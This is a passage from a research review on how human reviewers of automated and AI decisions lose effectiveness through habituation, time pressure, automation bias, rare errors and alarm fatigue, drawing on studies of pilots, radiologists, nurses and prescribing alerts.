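The value of a review step also depends on who bears the delay and the loss. Suppose a developer bears the whole delay but only a tenth of any loss. A step with a 50% catch rate that is worth $5 to the company is then worth only 50 cents to the developer, who would switch it off. Averages can also hide the worst cases. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost of $10, but a small company might not survive the loss.

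Users who switch off prompts to save time seem to make roughly this calculation. They account for 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined. The reports can't show whether those users chose badly, because they don't include everyone who turned prompts off and had no trouble. A better test would follow many users over time and record how often they are interrupted, what share of planted errors they catch and any changes they make to their settings. If the calculation describes how users behave, those who lose the most time and catch the fewest errors should be the first to turn prompts off.

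### Drift without a decision

An approval step can also gradually weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. In *The ETTO Principle* (short for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off), Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organisations always trade off the resources they spend on preparing an activity against those they spend on doing it. Reviewers prepare for an approval decision by reading the request, and they tend to read less when output matters most. Hollnagel regards such adjustments as a normal part of work, and they usually turn out fine.

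Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. These reports fit Hollnagel's principle that people trade off efficiency against thoroughness, but almost any behaviour would, since a slow and careful reviewer is also making that trade-off. The principle becomes testable if it predicts how review time changes with pressure. An experimenter could give reviewers the same requests under different output targets and see whether they spend less time when the target rises and more when it falls again.

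Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why such adjustments might add up in one direction. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as taking place within three boundaries, past which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push away from overload by saving effort. Both move the work towards the safety boundary, which people often can't see until they have crossed it.

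Backup protections make the boundary harder to see, because skipping one of several layers of defence usually has no visible effect. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. If a reviewer approves 100 requests unread, there is about a 90% chance that none of them causes harm. If a later safeguard stops nine out of ten harmful actions, the chance rises to about 99%. The reviewer comes to believe that skipping reviews is safe, while whoever runs the later safeguard may be relaxing it because a person has already approved the action.

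Rasmussen found that before the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each made cost-saving choices without seeing how they combined. He concluded that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps promoting them, and he preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and give workers practice in operating near it. For reviewers who approve AI decisions, that could mean telling them how many deliberately planted errors they missed last week.

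Testing for drift requires records of the same team over months or years. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. Approvals could rise because the agents improved, though the study's data on how much reviewers commented points more to habit. Drift in Rasmussen's sense also requires evidence that the safety margin shrank. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains why this shrinkage is hard to measure in software. Many of the useful signals, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a total whose parts keep changing as engineers alter the system.

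### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a reviewer with no pressure to save effort may be unable to do the job. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that more may depend on the human operator as an automatic system becomes more advanced. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

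Bainbridge argued that a human who monitors a computer's decisions in real time "has been given an impossible task." If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore can't confirm that the computer is following its rules as it works, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the organisation bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, there is little reason to trust that judgement about the result.

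This argument overstates the difficulty of some approvals, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A programmer may see at once that a command will delete the wrong folder, even if they couldn't write the command from memory. The argument is more convincing when the reviewer would have to repeat most of the computer's work, such as when software has combined dozens of data sources to rank a list of targets.

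Bainbridge also worried that operators would become less skilled over time, because early automated plants could rely on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would lack. She cited research showing that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. That limit may not apply to reviewers who constantly receive approval prompts. Her remark about logbooks applies more directly. Plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a reviewer can sign an approval without noticing what it is for.

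Several of her remedies reduce speed. Where a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, she wanted the computer to use methods and work at a pace that the person could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. She thought a person could not respond in time to a failure that develops within seconds, so such a system needs a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. To preserve skills, she suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift.

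Mitchell and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI agents, in which people regularly work unaided and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. An experimenter could test the claim about skill by comparing reviewers who follow such a schedule with reviewers who don't, provided that both groups work unaided on the same cases before and after. To test the claim about real-time checking, an experimenter could slow the software down and have it show its intermediate steps. If Bainbridge is right, reviewers should then catch more planted errors, and the improvement should be greatest where they can't judge the result just by looking at it.

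## Experiments on automation bias and time pressure

Researchers have tested how pilots, students, radiologists and members of the public use a machine's advice, sometimes under a time limit. Wrong advice usually makes people less accurate, but the results are much less consistent on whether time pressure makes this effect worse.

### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Automation Bias*, a 1990s study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots who were used to computer displays instead of dials. In simulated flights, the pilots could err by missing problems that the automation didn't report or by following automated messages that were wrong. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more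 often and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people.

Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. This makes it harder to investigate an approval after an accident, because a reviewer may sincerely describe a check that never happened.

Skitka's first experiment for NASA allows a cleaner comparison because half of the 80 students had no automated help. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. In the aided half, a monitor announced events and recommended responses, but it failed on 12 of 100 events, giving no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The students knew that the monitor was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

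| What the monitor did | Events | Correct responses with the monitor | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other unaided scores from the total. On the six events without a prompt, any response counted as correct.)

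The monitor helped overall because it was usually right. But students followed its wrong instructions about two times in three, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions. If students behaved the same way at other error rates, the monitor would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five.

The aided students followed the monitor's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust doesn't explain the result. They may have followed the mistakes because the joystick task needed constant attention and looking at a gauge meant looking away from it.

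Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarise what appears to be the same experiment by saying that unaided participants did better. They did better on the 12 events where the monitor failed, but the aided group had the higher total. Both comparisons matter to someone deciding whether to install such a system. The 12 failures matter more for judging an approval step, since the reviewer is there to catch them.

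### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

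The table shows how often the radiologists rated those 40 images correctly. The last column combines the results for right and wrong suggestions. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct on all 40 images |
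|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the most experienced group, which had five members, did better, by about one percentage point. Suggestions that were too high also swayed inexperienced radiologists the most, an error that could send healthy women for further tests.

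These figures come close to catch rates but may understate them, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong rating. The experiment also compares wrong advice only with right advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions sway radiologists, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

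Written cases produce a similar result, even when doctors have plenty of time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

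The doctors who received flawed advice got it on only three of their six patients. If the errors lowered their scores only on those three, the adjusted drop on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the average includes doctors who never looked at the advice. The effect on those who did was probably larger.

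An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors. But it included unaided reading for comparison, which the study by Dratsch and colleagues did not. The result suggests that people look less carefully where the software has found nothing.

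Not every study finds effects this large. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. Doctors also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors did not defer to it most of the time.

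*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check independently. Goh's result doesn't fit that pattern well, because a complicated diagnosis is hard to verify. The doctors may have already settled on their own answers and dismissed advice that disagreed, but the trial did not test this.

It may not matter much whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An organisation that adds a second human signature could therefore have the same problem if the second person sees the first person's conclusion before examining the case.

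### Experience, training and knowledge of AI

The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong advice best, but they still gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine doctors each read 20 brain scans, with and without AI, to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced.

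Each of those percentages is based on 30 readings, so the most experienced readers may have been more susceptible than they appear. The tasks also differed. A doctor can check whether a marked vessel bulges, but a suggested BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image and is probably harder to confirm at a glance.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

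People who know a little about AI may defer to it more than those who know the least. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

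This could worry an army that gives its officers a short introduction to AI before they use targeting software. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign anyone to a course, so their result can't show that a short course causes over-reliance. Their participants were also members of the public, with no military career or real aircraft at risk. An officer who has identified aircraft for years might behave more like the experienced radiologists.

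Skill can fade once people get used to the help, as Bainbridge predicted. Sánchez found one direct study of this in medicine, by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, how recently reviewers have worked without the software may predict their ability to catch its errors better than their years in the profession.

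### Whether haste increases reliance

Time pressure lowers accuracy even when people receive no advice. In *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), 24 trainee doctors answered 73.2% of untimed questions correctly but only 49.6% of timed ones. The timed questions were different and probably harder, since AI models also did worse on them. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers estimated the timed score at 56.5%. A hurried reviewer may therefore miss errors because they have too little time to think, even if they trust the AI no more than usual.

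An experiment can show that haste increases automation bias only if it separates this general loss of accuracy from a greater tendency to follow advice. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a reliable or unreliable aid. Participants under time pressure depended more on the aid, and their performance improved when it was highly reliable and suffered when it wasn't. In 2008, Rice and other colleagues had also reported greater dependence under time pressure.

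Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, got less encouraging results from a luggage-screening task. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. When the aid gave its advice before their own inspection, time pressure made them less accurate, with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the people working without the aid. Time pressure never improved performance, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

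Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely less on an aid under time pressure. But its main results concern accuracy, which can fall even if reliance rises. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a yes-or-no judgement. A person follows the aid in a share of cases and uses their own judgement in the rest. Each row compares an aid that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time.

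| Condition | Follows the aid | Accuracy of own judgement | Overall accuracy with the 95% aid | Overall accuracy with the 60% aid | Share of wrong advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 50% | 80% | 87.5% | 70% | 40% |
| Hurried, relies slightly more | 60% | 70% | 85% | 64% | 28% |
| Hurried, relies much more | 90% | 70% | 92.5% | 61% | 7% |

With the 95% aid, haste lowers accuracy if people rely on the aid a little more and raises it if they rely on it a lot more. Rice's drone operators and Rieger's luggage screeners could therefore both have relied more on their aids under time pressure, with opposite effects on their scores. With the 60% aid, haste lowers accuracy whether reliance rises a little or a lot.

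In both cases, reviewers also reject a smaller share of the wrong advice, even when overall accuracy goes up. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy could conclude that hurrying its reviewers had worked, when they had almost stopped catching the machine's errors. The good results would then come from the machine, and the approval step would add very little.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) studied what people skip when they search X-ray images of bags. Their 45 novice participants had 5 or 10 seconds per bag and saw only the part of the image under a small window that they moved with a mouse. People with less time detected fewer weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, they also uncovered less of the image before deciding. An automated aid that was right 85% of the time made performance slightly worse overall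 because it was not good enough to add to what people could do themselves.

If time ran out in that experiment, the bag counted as safe. An approval system with the same rule would approve anything the reviewer didn't decide on in time. Some of the harm attributed to haste may therefore depend on what the system does when the reviewer gives no answer.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study of professionals, and the 2026 paper extends it. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with estimates from a real AI model. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true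 percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had first been on the right side of the 25% threshold switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. Nineteen of these switches happened with the countdown and 19 without it. The AI reduced the average size of the experts' errors, but its advice corrected only 29 answers that were on the wrong side of the threshold, slightly fewer than the 38 it made wrong.

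The 7% figure is a share of all 560 estimates, including many where the AI was right and others where the expert was wrong from the start, so it does not measure how often experts accepted wrong advice. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the cases, for example, 38 switches would mean that at least 27% of its errors had overturned a correct judgement.

The equal counts don't rule out an effect of time pressure either. With only 19 switches in each condition, the true rate under pressure could be anywhere from about half to almost double the rate without it. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that real deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Pathologists usually make this estimate quickly anyway, so the ten-second limit may not have constrained them much.

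Average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The difference was statistically significant. However, the measure treats any change between the two rounds as a response to the AI, and two hurried estimates of the same image may differ anyway. The 2026 analysis used a different statistical model and also found that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, although they still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates.

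The evidence that haste made the errors larger is weaker. Among the 38 wrong switches, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but errors varied so much within each group of 19 that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| Experiment | Task | Time limits compared | What time pressure did |
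|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Finding targets in a simulated drone task | More or less time to evaluate the advice | Raised reliance; helped with a reliable aid and harmed with an unreliable one |
| Rieger and Manzey, advice first | Luggage screening | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Lowered accuracy with or without the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, advice afterwards | Luggage screening | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Lowered accuracy only without the aid |
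| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells | 10 seconds or no limit | Raised reliance, with no change in how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement |

On balance, the evidence suggests that people under time pressure give more weight to a machine's advice, but the effect may be small when they know the task well. In a missile-planning simulation, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people asked the automation for help more often as time got short but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. The clearest practical hint, from the luggage experiments, is that advice does less harm under pressure if people have already looked for themselves.

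### Long watches and rare errors

None of these experiments asked anyone to approve requests all day. Research on long, repetitive checking goes back to the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and were asked to report the occasional double step. Their performance showed what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection over time. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that.

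The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) recognised the same problem in cockpits, where pilots had become monitors of highly reliable computers, watching for faults that almost never occurred. A supervisor on the loop has much the same job, while a reviewer in the loop is busier because they must answer every request.

Even a busy reviewer may see very few dangerous requests, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After a long run of images without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

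Professionals also show the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a test set where half the women had cancer.

Errors become harder for a reviewer to catch as the system improves. If a system gets 10% of 1,000 requests wrong, a reviewer with Wolfe's miss rates would catch 84 of the 100 errors. If the system improved to 1% wrong, the reviewer would catch seven of the ten. The better system is still safer, because three errors get through instead of 16. But the reviewer now reads about 143 requests for every error caught, up from 12, which gives a manager under pressure to save time a stronger case for dropping the review.

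Wolfe's percentages may not apply to judging a drug order or a line of code, because those tasks differ from searching a picture for a tool. The effect is probably in the same direction, though, because a reviewer who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### Test sets and real work

The rare-target effect is a reason to distrust laboratory catch rates. Researchers need many errors to get a result with a few dozen participants, so they include far more errors than reviewers meet in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, ordinary screening found cancer in 5 women per 1,000.

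Laboratory reviewers could be more alert than reviewers at work because they see errors more often, or less careful because their mistakes have no consequences. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their experts were less diligent than in daily practice, partly because the images came without clinical background. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the share of AI errors that reviewers catch in the laboratory could be higher or lower than the share they catch at work.

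Short sessions also hide gradual changes. In the mammography experiment, the average reading time per image had fallen by the end of 50 images, according to RSNA. Practice may explain the fall, but a hospital reader who examines thousands of images has much longer to develop good or bad habits. Sample size is easier to fix than session length. For example, a trial of approval prompts for coding agents had 1,053 participants.

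Results can look different with real patients. The Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Saving time therefore did not make screening as a whole worse, and however susceptible the radiologists were to wrong advice, this did not cancel out the benefit. But the trial compared whole screening procedures and did not vary how long radiologists had for each image, so it can't show whether a hurried radiologist would have caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

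## Hospital and industrial records of ignored alarms

Hospital wards and factory control rooms have for years recorded how people respond to machine warnings in ordinary work. Researchers have used these records, sometimes with video, to find out whether people stop responding when there are too many warnings.

### Alarms, alerts and approvals

A bedside alarm sounds when a monitor measures something outside its set limits, such as low blood oxygen, or when a sensor slips. A prescribing alert appears on a doctor's screen when software finds a possible problem with an order, such as the patient's allergy to the drug. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) argues that alarms and alerts need separate treatment because they come from different sources and call for different responses.

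Hospital and industrial alarms are requests for a person to act, so they differ somewhat from approval prompts, which are requests to let the machine act.

| Interruption | What sets it off | If the person does nothing | Careless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside alarm | A reading outside the monitor's limits, or a sensor fault | The patient gets no help | Ignoring or silencing it |
| Prescribing alert | A possible problem with a doctor's order | The order waits | Overriding it unread |
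| Approval prompt | An action that the system proposes | The action waits | Approving it unread |

Unlike a tired nurse, who may not respond to an alarm at all, a tired reviewer has to answer the prompt, and approving is the easiest answer.

Prescribing alerts are closer to approvals, since one click dismisses the alert and lets the prescription go ahead. But the doctor proposes the action and the software issues the warning, so a doctor who overrides an alert is putting their own judgement above the machine's, which is the opposite of automation bias. High override rates may therefore show that people stop reading frequent interruptions, but not that they defer to machines.

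### Nurses on video

Christopher Bonafide, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, led two studies that used cameras in patients' rooms to time nurses' responses to alarms. The earlier study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015), recorded 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. The monitors produced 5,070 alarms.

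The researchers watched the footage and counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Among alarms about the patient's condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward were actionable.

They then timed how long the nurse took to come in, or look through a window or door, when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The table groups these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The modelled times come from a statistical model fitted to the data.

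| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, half answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

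The modelled response times rise steadily, as expected with alarm fatigue, but the raw ward figures are less consistent. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses' median response time to the next alarms was slightly shorter than in the other groups, but a quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer. That group included only 58 alarms, so a few patients could account for the result. The study was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

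The 2017 study was larger and could take such factors into account. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children in one unit over 551 hours. As Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports, the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and the adjusted median response to alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room took 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. The 2015 result therefore did not hold up in the better study, at least over that short a period. Other circumstances did matter:

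| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse had only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with a year or more |
| Child was under the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes for other children |
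| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if none had |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Nurses responded to bedside alarms a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* But when an alarm was actionable, they reached the patient in under a minute on average.

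### Fatigue or triage

Readers disagreed about what these times meant. A commentary published alongside the 2017 study described them as astonishing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. The hospital thought the quick responses to actionable alarms showed that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reported that the slow responses had not endangered any of the 100 patients.

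The nurses could not have answered every alarm promptly. The monitors produced about 21 alarms per hour of recording, so a nurse with three such patients would have had about 64 an hour. At two minutes per bedside visit, answering them all would have taken more than two hours of work each hour. An actionable alarm occurred about once every 11 hours of recording.

Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting to see whether an alarm continues can therefore be a sensible way to sort alarms, but it is dangerous if the patient's heart has stopped.

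Triage could explain most of the differences in response time in the 2017 study. A parent at the bedside can call for help, and a child whose earlier alarm needed treatment is more likely to need it again. The slower responses later in a shift look more like fatigue, although nurses may also learn during the day which patients are stable. The effect of experience is ambiguous, since veteran nurses may have learned to judge alarms well or just to ignore them.

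If nurses respond more slowly late in a shift only because they are sorting alarms, they should still respond quickly to actionable ones, whereas fatigue should slow all their responses. Fifty actionable alarms are too few to test this by hour of the shift with any confidence.

The definition of an actionable alarm may also make the nurses' responses look better than they were. Under the 2015 study's definition, an alarm is actionable if staff intervened or reviewers thought they should have. If a nurse arrived late and the child had already recovered, reviewers could easily have judged that no intervention was needed. Alarms answered quickly would then be more likely to count as actionable. Even so, I think triage explains more of the 2017 results than fatigue does, because the differences between kinds of alarm and patient are so large.

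Nurses need information to decide which alarms to answer first. Those in the 2015 study knew their patients, and a lethal heart rhythm had its own alarm, but the text message that most alarms sent to the nurse's phone contained only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse relying on the phone alone couldn't tell a loose sensor from a stopped heart. People reviewing AI decisions have a similar problem when all the prompts they receive look the same.

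### Reminders and drug alerts in New York

Prescribing alerts are easier to study in large numbers because clinicians respond to each one with a click. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners between January 2010 and June 2013. The clinicians worked for a network of health centres in and around New York City. About 1.27 million of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

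The study tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond well to a new alert and then gradually stop noticing it.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. This is a relative drop, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The table shows the acceptance rates that would result if every additional reminder caused the same relative drop and a clinician with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them.

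| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |

Beyond three reminders per visit, each additional one would reduce the total number clinicians accept. The median in the study was 3.2, so many clinicians may already have passed that point. The calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which an observational study can't establish. For example, clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders, although the researchers adjusted for how many conditions the patients had.

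About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was also associated with a 10% drop in acceptance.

This study supported neither part of the common view that busy people gradually become less responsive to alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. Of the six newly introduced reminders the researchers could follow over time, only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That decline probably came from patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

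Some of the apparent fatigue may be clinicians sticking to an earlier decision. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats. If a doctor decided in March that a reminder didn't apply to a patient, the same reason may still hold in June. In that case, an override rate that includes repeats counts one decision several times.

Clinicians' confidence in their own knowledge may also affect whether they accept warnings. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, though both groups accepted less than 1% of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

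The lack of a workload effect is weak evidence about haste, because the number of visits per year measures how much a clinician worked at these centres, not how fast. A part-time doctor with ten-minute appointments could have fewer visits than a full-time colleague with half-hour ones. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, and they compared clinicians with each other rather than comparing each clinician's quiet and busy days.

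Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitisation. The health centres had used the same records software since 2003, so clinicians may already have been in the habit of ignoring reminders when these six appeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

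### How many overrides are mistakes

Doctors override most prescribing alerts. An older review that Ancker and colleagues cite put the share between 49% and 96%. A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found almost the same range, 46% to 96%. The newest data in the 2020 review date from 2017, so doctors may respond differently to the software hospitals use now.

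An override can be the right decision. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or a doctor may know that a recorded allergy is a mistake. Many of the studies had pharmacists or doctors go through patients' charts and decide whether each override was appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, and it varied with the type of alert:

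| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |

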